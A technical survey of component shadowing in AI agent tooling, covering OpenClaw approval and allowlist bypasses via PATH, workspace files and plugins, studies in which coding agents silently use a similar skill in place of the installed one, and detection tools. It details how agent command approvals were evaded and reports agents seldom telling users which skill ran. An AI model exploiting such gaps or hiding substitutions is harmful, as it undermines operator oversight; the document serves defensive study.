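Recording only the name causes the fewest interruptions and works on machines that keep `jq` in different places. OpenClaw's approvals for commands on nodes used to work roughly this way. According to GCVE's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, OpenClaw checked the details of an approved command but did not record which file a bare name such as `tr` referred to. If a PATH search found a different file after the approval, the node ran that file instead.

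GitHub rated this flaw high severity and classified it partly as a "time-of-check time-of-use" error, in which something changes between a check and the action that depends on it. Since version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the program's real location and used that location when it runs the command.

In a related flaw, OpenClaw removed trailing spaces from names in the text it showed the operator but kept them when it ran the command, so two different names could look identical on the approval screen. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25123* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 4.8. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.25.

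### Commands found through PATH

Operators can restrict OpenClaw to an allowlist. The `safeBins` setting lists commands, such as `jq`, that can then run without individual approval. The maintainers tightened the check behind this setting in three releases in February 2026.

| Fixed in | What OpenClaw had accepted | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.19 | A program with a listed name and suitable arguments, in any directory | Influence over the gateway's PATH or the environment in which it started |
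| 2026.2.22 | A program with a listed name in a directory taken from PATH | Influence over one of the trusted directories |
| 2026.2.24 | A program with a listed name in a default directory, including some that package managers use | Permission to write to one of those directories |

OSV's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026) describes the earliest of these flaws. To fix it, OpenClaw began requiring programs to come from a trusted directory, but it trusted every directory that was on the gateway's PATH at startup, including any that the user's own programs could write to. PATH therefore determined both which program OpenClaw found and whether OpenClaw trusted it.

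OpenClaw 2026.2.22 stopped trusting directories merely because they were on PATH. It also fixed a second weakness, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25479* (2026) describes in its copy of GHSA-qhrr-grqp-6x2g. Earlier versions checked a program but then gave the shell only its name, so the shell did its own search and could find a different file. OpenClaw now gives the shell the full path of the checked file.

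The default list of trusted directories still included `/usr/local/bin` and `/opt/homebrew/bin`, where users and package managers such as Homebrew install programs. OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* (2026) attributes the remaining flaw to a check that considered only a program's directory. Version 2026.2.24 reduced the default list to `/bin` and `/usr/bin`. An operator who installed `jq` through Homebrew can add `/opt/homebrew/bin` back, but OpenClaw will then trust any program there that has a listed name.

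The maintainers rated the earliest flaw medium because an attacker would first have to influence how the gateway starts, although its CVSS scores are 7.8 and 7.3. GHSA-qhrr-grqp-6x2g scores 6.9 in Positive Technologies' entry and 6.2 in GitLab's *GHSA-qhrr-grqp-6x2g* (2026). GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2 scores 5.7 (medium) under one version of CVSS and 7.0 (high) under another. None of these advisories reports an attack.

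CVE-2026-24763, fixed earlier in version 2026.1.29, also involved PATH but was a different kind of flaw. OpenClaw can run commands in a Docker container to isolate them from the rest of the machine. It handled PATH unsafely when building shell commands for the container, so a logged-in user who could control environment variables could influence what ran there.

MITRE's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026) classifies this flaw as command injection, in which input changes the command itself. Recording the approved program's path would not have been enough to prevent it, because the problem isn't a search finding the wrong file. The flaw scores 8.8, higher than any of the `safeBins` flaws. The maintainers added tests to stop it from returning, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed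 no known exploitation on 4 February, two days after the record appeared.

### Programs that belong to skills

Some OpenClaw skills use their own command-line programs. If an operator turns on the `autoAllowSkills` setting, the agent can run these programs without asking each time. GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6 describes a flaw in how OpenClaw recognised these programs.

To decide whether to ask the operator for approval, OpenClaw compared only the last part of a program's path with the names of the skills' programs. A command that specified another file with the same name, such as `./skill-bin`, could therefore pass as the skill's own `skill-bin`, even though the slash specifies an exact file. The advisory calls this a skill-name collision, but the names that collided belonged to programs, and neither skill instructions nor the order of skill folders played a part.

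According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25441* (2026), the flaw affected only gateways where the operator had turned on automatic approval for skills, restricted commands to an allowlist, and told OpenClaw to ask about any command not on that list. Default installations were not affected. Positive Technologies still lists the flaw's severity as 7.3, and GitLab's *GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6* (2026) lists it as 7.0, because skipping the approval request could let an unapproved program do serious damage. Neither entry mentions an attack.

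Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has automatically approved a skill's program only if the command uses the program's bare name and that name resolves to the program's trusted path on the machine where skills run. A command that includes a directory no longer qualifies, even if the path ends in the program's name.

### Settings in a workspace file

An operator can also trust a directory because the product's maker filled it. OpenClaw treats its directories of bundled plugins and hooks (code that runs automatically at certain events) this way. But a setting specifies the location of each directory, and until version 2026.3.31 a file in the workspace could change both settings.

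A repository can include a `.env` file, which holds settings for programs that run in the project. In CVE-2026-41396, this file could make OpenClaw look for its bundled plugins in a different directory. CVE-2026-41336 was the same flaw for hooks. OpenClaw trusted whatever it found in the new directory as if it were the original files, so an attacker didn't need to write to the original, protected directory.

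Both attacks required the operator to load a workspace that the attacker controlled. The maintainers rated both flaws high, and VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, gave each a score of 8.5. In GCVE's *GHSA-QCJ9-WWGW-6GM8* (2026), the maintainers say they rated the plugin flaw high rather than critical because it depended on a hostile workspace and was "not a universal remote break".

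Some bundled hooks are on by default, according to OSV's *GHSA-3qpv-xf3v-mm45* (2026), so a replacement could run without the user choosing to enable a hook. A single code change fixed both flaws. In late April, CISA listed no known exploitation of either, according to MITRE's *Arbitrary Hook Code Execution via OPENCLAW_BUNDLED_HOOKS_DIR Environment Variable Override* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-41396* (2026).

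Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry on CVE-2026-53819 describes a similar flaw, in which a workspace `.env` file could determine which Homebrew program OpenClaw ran when it installed a skill's requirements. Exploiting it required the operator to use the affected installation feature in a workspace containing such a file. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and version 2026.5.27 fixed it. Until they updated, operators could avoid the problem by not installing skills from untrusted workspaces. The entry doesn't report any exploitation.

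Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry on CVE-2026-53846 describes the same problem with the package manager that installs OpenClaw's own dependencies, and gives it a score of 7.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53865* (2026) describes a third case, in which a PATH derived from the workspace could change which program OpenClaw used to move files to the trash. Either the March fix missed these settings or later code introduced them. Protecting only the two directory settings was not enough, because other settings also determined which code ran.

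### Workspace plugins that claimed a channel's name

OpenClaw used to load plugins from the current workspace without asking, so running it inside a cloned repository could execute code from the repository's author. Version 2026.3.12 began requiring users to explicitly trust a workspace plugin before it runs, according to GCVE's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026).

That rule did not cover every route by which OpenClaw could load a plugin. Each channel, such as a connection to a chat service, has an identifier that OpenClaw uses to find the right plugin when a user sets up the channel or logs in. A workspace plugin could use the same identifier as a bundled channel. GCVE's *GHSA-2QRV-RC5X-2G2H* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-41295, reports that such a plugin could run, even while disabled, if a user simply set up the bundled channel from a workspace that contained the plugin. Version 2026.4.2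 fixed this by ignoring untrusted workspace copies during setup.

Version 2026.4.10, eight days later by its number, fixed CVE-2026-43571, a nearly identical flaw in a different lookup. OpenClaw also looked up channels in a catalogue during setup, and that lookup could find the workspace plugin before the bundled one. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry, the fix sends catalogue lookups through trusted locations and excludes the workspace when setup shouldn't use it.

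The maintainers had a suitable rule in March, but each piece of code that found plugins had to apply it. They fixed at least four lookups that did not:

| Fixed in | Lookup | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.4.2 | Setup and login for a built-in channel | CVE-2026-41295 |
| 2026.4.9 | Sign-in choices for a provider | CVE-2026-43569 |
| 2026.4.10 | The catalogue used to set up channels | CVE-2026-43571 |
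| 2026.5.22 | Discovery of plugins in setup mode | CVE-2026-62222 |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-43569* (2026) explains that the provider flaw could also enable a workspace plugin automatically when setup ran without a person answering questions. OSV's *CVE-2026-62222* (2026) covers the last flaw in the table. Another flaw, CVE-2026-45004, arose because provider setup code treated the current directory as a trusted search location. The maintainers removed that directory from the search and added a test, according to Corgea's *CVE-2026-45004*. Unix distributions, Perl and Go had removed the current directory from their own searches years earlier.

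All five flaws were in setup code. It may have to find a plugin before the normal loading process begins, so someone adding a check to that process can easily overlook it. Go had a similar problem in 2021, when its main command and its helper cgo searched for the same compiler from different folders.

A safer design would send every plugin request through one function that applies the trust rule and includes untrusted candidates only when the caller explicitly requests them. The April fix for the catalogue partly relies on an option that tells a lookup to exclude the workspace, so a developer who forgets such an option in a new lookup may include the workspace again.

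GitHub rates CVE-2026-41295 as moderate, while VulnCheck gives it a score of 8.5, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-41295* (2026). GitHub's rating assumes that an attacker could make limited changes to data but couldn't read it or interrupt the service. VulnCheck assumes serious harm in all three respects. The advisory states that the plugin's code ran inside OpenClaw's own process, which fits VulnCheck's assessment better. The catalogue flaw scores 7.7 in OSV's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026). Neither advisory reports an attack, and CISA listed no known exploitation of the catalogue flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026).

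### How the trusted-operator model affects severity

The maintainers' ratings depend on which attackers they expect OpenClaw to defend against. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that each gateway should serve one operator, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can change the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. Approvals are "guardrails for operator intent" and do not protect hostile users of the same gateway from one another.

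On this view, a flaw is less serious if the attacker must already control the gateway's PATH or be able to write to the machine's program directories, because someone with that much access can often run programs anyway. The maintainers therefore have a reasonable case for rating the `safeBins` flaws medium.

They accept that some flaws in approvals matter even under the model. In their note on the hidden spaces, they say the flaw matters even on a gateway with a single trusted operator, because the operator approved one command and OpenClaw ran another. Their advisories on workspace settings also distinguish the operator, whom they trust, from lower-trust input that reaches the gateway, so opening a stranger's repository doesn't make its author a trusted operator.

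This security model is harder to apply to the agent itself. OpenClaw's documentation tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the language model, and an allowlist is one way to limit the damage. But the agent may run under the operator's account and be able to write to some of the same directories. If so, the requirement that an attacker be able to write there is easier to meet than on a machine where only people install programs.

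The number of affected users is also hard to judge. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw by default runs commands on gateways and nodes without asking for approval, so an attacker has no approval request to bypass if the operator keeps that default. The flaws in `safeBins` and skill approvals affected people who had chosen stricter settings and presumably relied on them. The workspace flaws could affect people who had never changed their approval settings.

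CISA's entries for the sandbox flaw and the two directory settings are all dated within two days of the public CVE record, so they are weak evidence about what happened later, especially because a log of command names alone would not reveal an attack.

### Approving the contents

In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported a comparable flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136. A project can contain a file that lists MCP servers, giving each server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a server once, then tied the approval to the server's name. If someone changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking.

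An attacker needed write access to that file, which a contributor to a shared repository might have. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by asking for approval again whenever a server's entry changes.

In Cursor's case, the entry stayed in the same file under the same name while its contents changed, so recording its location would not have helped. No second server had to compete for the name, and no search path led to the wrong place. Recording the full path does prevent the OpenClaw flaws in which a search through PATH finds a different program.

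A script runner is a program that takes a script's file name and runs the script. Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, whose approvals did not record the script's contents for certain runners, including `tsx` and `jiti`. Someone could get approval for a harmless script and then change the file, and OpenClaw would run the new version under the old approval. The runner was still the approved program at the approved path. Averlon gives the flaw a score of 8.1, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.11.

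OpenClaw could detect such a change by comparing the script's hash with the approved one immediately before running the file. But every legitimate edit would also change the hash and require another approval. If an agent rewrites a script many times a day, the operator would get constant requests and might start approving them without reading them. Approving a hash is more practical for programs and scripts that seldom change.

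Even an exact hash covers only the files the system includes in it. An approved Python script, for example, may import a module from its own folder, and that module can change while the script stays the same. According to its documentation, OpenClaw records the exact request in each approval and tries to cover local files the command uses directly, but it doesn't follow everything a script runner might load. The documentation recommends sandboxes and separate host machines for stronger protection.

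## What changes when one skill runs in place of another

Two skills that do the same job often differ only in details, such as the format of a message or which files to leave alone, so an agent that uses the wrong one may finish the task and give the user no sign that anything changed. Two studies from October 2026 measured what the user loses. Yan and colleagues let coding agents choose between two installed skills. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) gave models the full text of both skills.

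### How Yan and colleagues built their test

The researchers began with 20,947 public repositories that contained skills. They retrieved each repository's files from a recorded commit and worked out which skills Claude Code would load. This gave 5,106 lists of the skills available in a single session. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills appear in the same list as another skill that does the same job. The real share is probably higher, because public repositories rarely include developers' personal skills and plugins.

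To find pairs for the experiment, the researchers matched skills with similar names and descriptions, which produced 822,109 candidate pairs. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read a random sample of 3,754 pairs and confirmed that the two skills did the same job in 1,639 of them. The researchers ran 312 of these. In 84 pairs, both skills came from the same project. In the other 228, the second skill came from a different author, as if the user had added it.

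To measure what each skill contributes, the paper defines a core function as a requirement that the skill's text states, that a competent model would usually not meet without the skill, and that someone can check in the result. A required format for commit messages could be one. Before any run, GPT-6 Astra listed each skill's core functions and ranked them, putting those with strong wording such as "must" or "never" first. Fidelity is the share of the first three applicable core functions that a run fulfils. A core function is exclusive if the other skill in the pair doesn't ask for the same behaviour. In these pairs, 73% of the applicable core functions were exclusive.

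Each pair of skills had a small repository and one request, which described the goal without naming a skill. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5) carried out the request with the installed skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the installed skill plus an unrelated one. Other runs changed the order in which the skills were listed or moved the similar skill to another folder. The study covers 6,368 runs, including repeats and a later test of a remedy.

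### Why a pass-or-fail test misses the loss

In the `checkpoint` case, the project's skill saves a note for the next worker and forbids any change to Git. When Haiku 4.5 used the similar skill instead, it completed the task but also committed the work. A completion test passes both runs because it allows any competent way of doing the job, so only a test that checks for changes to Git can distinguish them.

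The averages follow the same pattern. Agents completed 57.2% of tasks with only the installed skill and 58.1% with only the similar one, but the share of the installed skill's first three core functions that they fulfilled fell from 57.3% to 46.3%. A completion test would have shown almost no difference even if every run had used the wrong skill.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work and found that 92 had no statistically significant effect on whether tasks passed. Adding skills raised the average pass rate only from 76.6% to 76.9%. If adding a skill hardly changes the pass rate, nobody can tell from that rate when another skill has run in its place. The few skills that did help supplied procedures the agent would otherwise have left out, and losing one of those could lower the pass rate.

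*SkillCoach* (2026) reports that most agents did worse when their library also contained unrelated skills and similar but inapplicable ones, even though the right skills were still there. The final score didn't show whether an agent had picked the wrong skill, skipped a step or forgotten a check.

### What the installed skill lost

Adding a similar skill reduced the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill.

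| Skills available | Used the installed skill | Used only the other skill | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 69.7% | | 30.3% |
| Installed and unrelated | 63.9% | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| Installed and similar | 49.9% | 12.1% | 38.0% |

Yan and colleagues summarise this by saying that a similar skill takes one run in five from the installed skill. In their table, only about 12 of those 20 percentage points went to the similar skill, and most of the rest went to runs that used no skill. An unrelated skill increased the no-skill runs nearly as much.

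Fidelity fell by 2.6 points on average. It fell by 5.6 points on exclusive core functions but didn't fall on core functions that both skills required. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The average losses in fidelity are small partly because half the runs still used the installed skill.

The paper distinguishes two ways to lose a core function. In substitution, the agent uses the similar skill instead of the installed one. In interference, the agent uses the installed skill but the result still changes, for example because it also follows the other skill's instructions. Substitution accounted for 36% of the lost fidelity, and runs that used the installed skill accounted for 20%. The largest share, 45%, came from runs that used neither skill. This share is hard to explain because an unrelated skill led to almost as many such runs without lowering average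 fidelity.

Agents with very large libraries also tend to load no skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, added 1,000 irrelevant skills to those each task needed. The share of needed skills that agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs that loaded none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Task success fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* instead attributes most of the decline in a library of 202 skills to wrong choices, which it calls "skill shadowing". The term there covers any wrong choice in a growing library, whether or not two skills share a name.

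Users would seldom learn of a substitution from the agent. Yan and colleagues found 113 runs in which the similar skill replaced the installed one, and only one final reply (0.9%) named the skill that had run. The agent never mentioned in these runs that another suitable skill existed or asked the user to choose.

### The pairs that shared a name

Only 81 of the 312 pairs had the same name. In the main comparison, both skills were in the project's skill folder, which can't hold two subfolders with the same name, so the researchers added a suffix to the second, as in `checkpoint-2`. Most of the study therefore measures how a model chooses between two skills it can see. The order of the list changed how often the model used the installed skill by only 0.6 points.

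For the 81 pairs, the researchers also put the similar skill in the user's personal folder, which takes precedence over the project folder in Claude Code. The project's skill then disappeared from the list in all 243 runs. Its use fell by 35.0 points and fidelity by 3.9. The model still read the overridden skill's files in the project folder in 29.2% of these runs, and in 53.1% of those with Opus 5. Claude Code's precedence rule removes a skill from the list but leaves its files readable, so it doesn't fully determine which instructions the model reads.

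When the similar skill came from a plugin, Claude Code listed both the plugin's copy and the project's, with a prefix on the plugin's. Models used the project's copy in 58.0% of runs and the plugin's in 2.9%.

The researchers repeated the main comparison on Codex with three OpenAI models and 193 of the pairs. The similar skill reduced use of the installed one by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 on Claude Code for the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive core functions fell by 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 on Claude Code, and task completion again did not fall. The effect is therefore not limited to Claude Code, although the researchers tested personal and plugin folders only there.

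Several choices in the study limit how well its results apply to ordinary users. The pairs are real skills that appear benign, so the results don't show what a malicious skill would do. The researchers also raised Claude Code's limit on the length of the skill list. Under the normal limit, 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions, leaving the model with less information for choosing between the skills. GPT-6 Astra wrote the requests and judged most of the results. Its verdicts on core functions agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, but the agreement was slightly below the level researchers usually want for firm conclusions.

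### A guard at the first read

In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it did so before changing any file. A check at that moment can therefore act before the wrong instructions affect the work.

Yan and colleagues built such a check as a hook that runs before each tool call. If the model tries to open the similar skill before reading the installed one, the hook blocks the call and returns an instruction to use the installed skill. The hook makes no reference to any core function. It also blocks access to the similar skill once the installed one is in use.

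The test of the guard covered 187 combinations of skill pair and model in which the model had earlier opened the similar skill first. The guard refused 179 attempts to open the similar skill, and the model switched to the installed skill after 96% of those refusals. Across all runs, the guard added 9.1 percentage points to the share of exclusive core functions fulfilled. Runs that it redirected did as well as runs that had opened the installed skill unprompted. Task completion didn't change significantly.

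The guard must be told beforehand which skill is the installed one and which is its rival, and the researchers supplied this for every pair. In practice, someone would have to recognise that two skills do the same job and decide which should run. Yan and colleagues suggest that platforms let a project declare which skill must take precedence and save the choice for each pair, much as a lock file does. The guard would then enforce a person's earlier decision about which skill to trust.

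It also does nothing in a run that opens neither skill. The researchers tested it only with both skills in the project folder, so the results don't show how well it works when a personal skill has removed the project's copy from the list.

### When the model reads both skills

Choosing the right file may not be enough if the model also reads the other one. To study this separately, Razmara and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as commit messages, bug reports and database queries. They put both skills from a pair in the model's instructions and told it to follow every rule that applied. Each skill had six rules and a worked example, and a program checked every rule.

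| Kind of rule | Rules per skill | Example from the commit-message pair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 1 | One skill wants the first line to start with a type such as `feat:`, the other with a ticket number |
| Shared | 1 | Both want a line stating whether the change was tested |
| Entangled | 1 | Each wants a particular line at the end, which is possible with careful arrangement |
| Exclusive | 3 | One skill wants a line about risk, the other a line about undoing the change |

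Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but only 61% to 62% of each skill's rules on average when two conflicting skills were loaded together. Compliance did not change when the second skill was unrelated. The conflict explains little of the drop, because only one rule in each skill contradicts a rule in the other.

The models seldom blended the two skills. In 45% to 78% of outputs, depending on the model, they followed all three rules unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other. Razmara and colleagues call this takeover. In the commit-message pair, for instance, Qwen3-4B left out the line about risk even though the other skill had no rule against including it. Swapping the order of the two files often changed which skill a model followed. Some models tended to follow the first skill and others the second.

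The worked examples caused much of the takeover. When only one skill kept its example, that skill accounted for most of the takeovers on five of the six models tested. When both files ended with the same example, written to satisfy both skills, takeover fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs. The models seem to have copied an example's format even when they were also told to follow other rules.

These skills are artificial, with rules chosen to interact, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so Razmara and colleagues also examined the published runs from Yan and colleagues' study. When Claude Code used both skills, it met the requirements exclusive to the installed skill about 8 points less often than in the matching run with that skill alone. This suggests that interference also affects real skills, though less strongly. The runs that used both skills were not randomly selected,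 so something else about them could explain part of the difference.

### Merging two skills into one

A guard protects one skill by giving up the other. Razmara and colleagues looked for a way to keep both. They named one skill in each pair as the primary, and its rule applies where the two contradict. A model can then follow ten rules: the primary skill's six, plus the other skill's three exclusive rules and its entangled one. A model that follows only the primary skill scores 60%.

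| What the model received | Achievable rules followed | Outputs with takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 58–60% | 45–78% |
| Both skills and a statement of which has priority | 62–71% | 36–82% |
| Both skills and an instruction to apply both | 69–89% | 0–46% |
| One merged skill written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 0% |

Stating a priority barely helped. The instruction to apply both skills worked much better on the two strongest models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1, but only about one output in five followed all ten rules. With the merged file, 68% to 94% of outputs followed all ten, depending on the model.

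The quality of the merged file depended on which model wrote it. When the seven models merged the skills for themselves, they followed 71% to 95% of the achievable rules. Most of the merged file's benefit over a plain list of rules came from its worked example, which helped only if it was correct. When one version of the merge required the models to label each pair of interacting rules, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 pairs correctly, and the other models labelled between 2 and 39 correctly.

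*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) merges publicly available skills with a more elaborate procedure. The procedure breaks each skill into separate requirements, records when each one applies, compares them, and sets a condition or priority for those that conflict. Task completion was 3.8 to 4.8 points higher with the merged skills than with skills that a model had rewritten, criticised and revised. But task completion did not reveal the loss in Yan and colleagues' study. In a human audit, the procedure found 50 of 60 incompatible pairs of requirements. In a separate test with artificial coding skills, the merged file retained 54 of 60 source requirements.

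*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a merge dropped an important detail. The research agents in the study wrote short lessons for themselves, also called skills, and a model merged similar ones. In one case, a rule that calculations must use 32-bit precision became a rule to use whatever precision the task required, with no precision specified. In the other, general advice about checking brackets replaced a note about one particular missing parenthesis. The same error later returned, and an attempt that had only the merged advice failed to fix it. The merging model was instructed to remove specific details, so a merge that copies rules word for word should lose fewer of them. Merging still improved results by an average of 2.2% across the study's tests, though deleting unused lessons improved them by 4.1%.

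Merging a vetted skill with another also produces a new text, which the reviewer's approval of the original doesn't cover. The reviewer would have to check that the merged file kept every important requirement, and repeat the check whenever either source skill changed and someone merged them again.

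## Detecting that a component has been replaced

A reviewer can repeat a check only after learning that an approved file has changed or that another file has taken its name. Checking the approved file for changes won't reveal shadowing, which leaves that file intact. Detection can happen before anything runs, when a program loads its components, or while the program is working. Early detection can prevent harm but requires predicting which file will run. Later methods record which file did run, sometimes after it has done damage.

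### Listing every candidate

An administrator can find shadowing in advance by repeating the program's search without stopping at the first match. In the Bash shell, `type git` shows what the name `git` would run, and `type -a git` lists every match. For a skill called `review`, the administrator would look in every folder the agent reads, note each copy's path and hash, and compare the hashes with a record of approved contents kept where the agent can't write.

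| Copy that would run | Other copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the record | None | Nothing has changed |
| Matches the record | At least one differs | The vetted copy runs now, but a change in the search order could replace it |
| Differs from the record | At least one matches | Another copy is shadowing the vetted one |
| Differs from the record | None matches | Someone has edited, updated or removed the vetted copy |

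The list is accurate only for the user, starting folder and product version that the administrator tested. It can also go out of date during a session, because Claude Code adds skills from subfolders as the model works in them.

Companies can compare copies across machines. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* describes an inventory of the skills on developers' computers, which covers personal folders, project folders and some plugins. For each skill, it shows where the copies are, which agents can load them and how many versions of `SKILL.md` there are, judged by their hashes. If there is more than one version, an administrator can group the machines by hash and compare the texts. StepSecurity warns that the hashes don't show which copy is "current or correct". The inventory has no column for precedence, so the administrator has to work out which of two copies on one machine would load.

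StepSecurity hashed only `SKILL.md` for its count, so two copies with the same instructions but different scripts have the same hash. The hashes in OpenClaw's shared skill library cover every file, so they would differ. For skills from the ClawHub registry, OpenClaw also has a `verify` command, which fetches the registry's security verdict on the installed version. That verdict applies only to the named ClawHub skill and doesn't show whether a copy from elsewhere has taken over its name.

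Even a hash of the whole folder doesn't cover packages that the skill downloads. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Of the 4,259 that use npm packages, 69.6% had no lock file, compared with fewer than 10% of mainstream npm projects. Without a lock file, an approved folder can stay the same while a new installation downloads different package versions.

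### Testing how programs search

Researchers have also built tools that test a program for unsafe searches before anyone exploits them. Kwon and Su (2010), in *Automatic Detection of Unsafe Component Loadings*, ran 28 popular Windows programs and recorded every request for a DLL, the folders Windows would search and the file it loaded. A script then looked for two problems. In a "resolution failure", Windows found no file, so anyone able to write to a searched folder could supply one. In a "resolution hijacking", Windows found a file but had searched at least one other folder first.

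Kwon and Su found 1,768 unsafe loadings across Windows XP and Vista, about 95% of them resolution hijackings. In most of these, the folder searched first was the application's own, which ordinary users usually can't write to. The total therefore consists mainly of cases where Windows searches another folder before the one that holds the real library, whether or not an attacker could use that folder. Kwon and Su still considered these hijackings serious because most Windows users at the time had administrator rights.

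A search for remote attacks among the much smaller number of missing libraries found 19 flaws that could let an outsider run code. In some cases, a program opening a document also searched the document's folder for a missing library. Add-ons caused several of the flaws. For example, a third-party printer driver caused Word to look for a missing library.

Microsoft opened a security case and worked with the researchers on patches. *Automatic Detection of Unsafe Dynamic Component Loadings* (Kwon and Su, 2012) extended the work to Linux and found more than 4,000 unsafe loadings in total, with the more severe problems on Windows. Both versions of the tool can find only the loadings that happen during a test run. Later research addressed this by analysing a program's code to identify the libraries it might request. On nine Windows applications, this analysis found many more unsafe loadings than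 the earlier method.

*STING* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) instead looks for directories that an attacker can write to. Its tool watches a Linux program as it resolves names. When the search reaches such a directory, the tool creates a test case to see whether the program defends itself. It found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs on Ubuntu and Fedora. That is far fewer than Kwon and Su's total, but each is a flaw that someone can fix, while many of the unsafe DLL loadings were harmless unless the attacker already had administrator rights.

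Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that completely preventing these attacks requires knowing both the state of the file system and what the programmer intended. An automatic tool can inspect the file system, but it usually can't tell whether a developer wanted the local copy.

*Pig in a Poke* (2025) presents LinkZard, a tool for finding Windows programs that follow a link to an unintended file. This differs from shadowing because no second component competes for the name, but in both cases a trusted name leads to the wrong file. LinkZard found 55 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 120 commercial programs, and the vendors have confirmed and patched 49 of them.

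### Conflicts between Python packages

By default, pip installs all Python packages into the same folder, so if two packages contain a module with the same path, the second installation overwrites the first one's file. A hash check can detect this change. If the two modules are in different folders, both files remain and Python loads the one it finds first.

In *ModuleGuard*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that predicts both kinds of conflict without installing anything. It reads a package's configuration files, works out where each module would go, and does the same for its dependencies. The predicted module paths exactly matched a real installation for about 96% of the packages in their tests. They then applied the tool to PyPI as of March 2023 and to 3,711 popular GitHub projects.

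| What they examined | Kind of conflict | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version of each PyPI package | Same module path as an unrelated package | 21.45% |
| All 4.2 million package versions on PyPI | Same name as a standard Python module | 8.17% |
| All 4.2 million package versions on PyPI | Same module path in two packages that install together | 3.07% |
| Popular GitHub projects, including past versions | Same module path in two packages that install together | About 14% |

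The 21.45% figure overstates the danger because shared files matter only if a user installs both packages. Many of the shared files are also trivial. For example, more than 1,000 packages install an empty or meaningless file at the top level because of a packaging mistake.

Conflicts with standard modules are hard for a package's author to notice, because the author's module normally loads when working in the project folder, but the standard module loads for someone who installs the package. An administrator who listed the candidates on the author's machine would therefore predict the wrong result for users.

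Comparing file contents removed most of the alerts for GitHub projects. Of the 519 projects with overwritten files, only 108 had files whose contents differed, and 65 of those still had the problem in their latest version. The researchers sent 35 reports, and 12 projects fixed the conflict, most by removing a package they didn't need. Some developers had added the extra package because it made a strange error disappear, without knowing that one package was overwriting another.

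The tool doesn't check whether a program ever imports the overwritten module, so some of the remaining alerts are harmless too. Zhu and colleagues want pip to keep packages in separate folders, as some other languages' installers do, or at least warn users before overwriting a file.

### Scanning what a skill contains

When a new copy of a skill differs from the approved one, someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Content scanners can help by looking for malicious instructions or security flaws.

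A replacement can be dangerous even if its author meant well. Li and colleagues excluded deliberate malware and looked for accidental flaws in ClawHub skills. Two of the risks they examined, vulnerable dependencies and unsafe code, are familiar from ordinary packages. The other two arise from the way agents work. `SKILL.md` may contain a risky installation command, which the agent may follow, and a skill may print a password or key, which then enters the model's context. The researchers read all 3,428 cases that their four main detectors flagged. This and the rest of the labelling took about two person-months.

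| What the detector looked for | Cases flagged | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Download-and-run commands in installation instructions | 202 | 95.0% |
| Vulnerable packages that the skill actually imports | 1,419 | 44.2% |
| Code that could run an attacker's commands | 848 | 37.1% |
| Printed passwords or keys | 433 | 5.1% |

Detectors did worst when a decision depended on context. A download command is easy to recognise, but a program can't easily tell whether a printed value is a password or a harmless setting. Whether one skill should replace another also depends on context, so a detector for harmful replacements would probably raise many false alarms.

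Confirmed flaws also differed in how exploitable they were. Of the 1,555 skills with a known vulnerability in a dependency, only 3.0% let the agent's input reach the vulnerable function. But 21 of 22 sampled flaws in the skills' own code could be exploited in a sandbox. When the researchers gave 200 flagged skills to a live agent running GPT-4o mini, an attacker's command ran in 48.5% of cases. The command almost always ran in the agent's own shell before the skill had started, and it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of cases. Scanning a skill's files would not reveal a weakness in the agent's shell.

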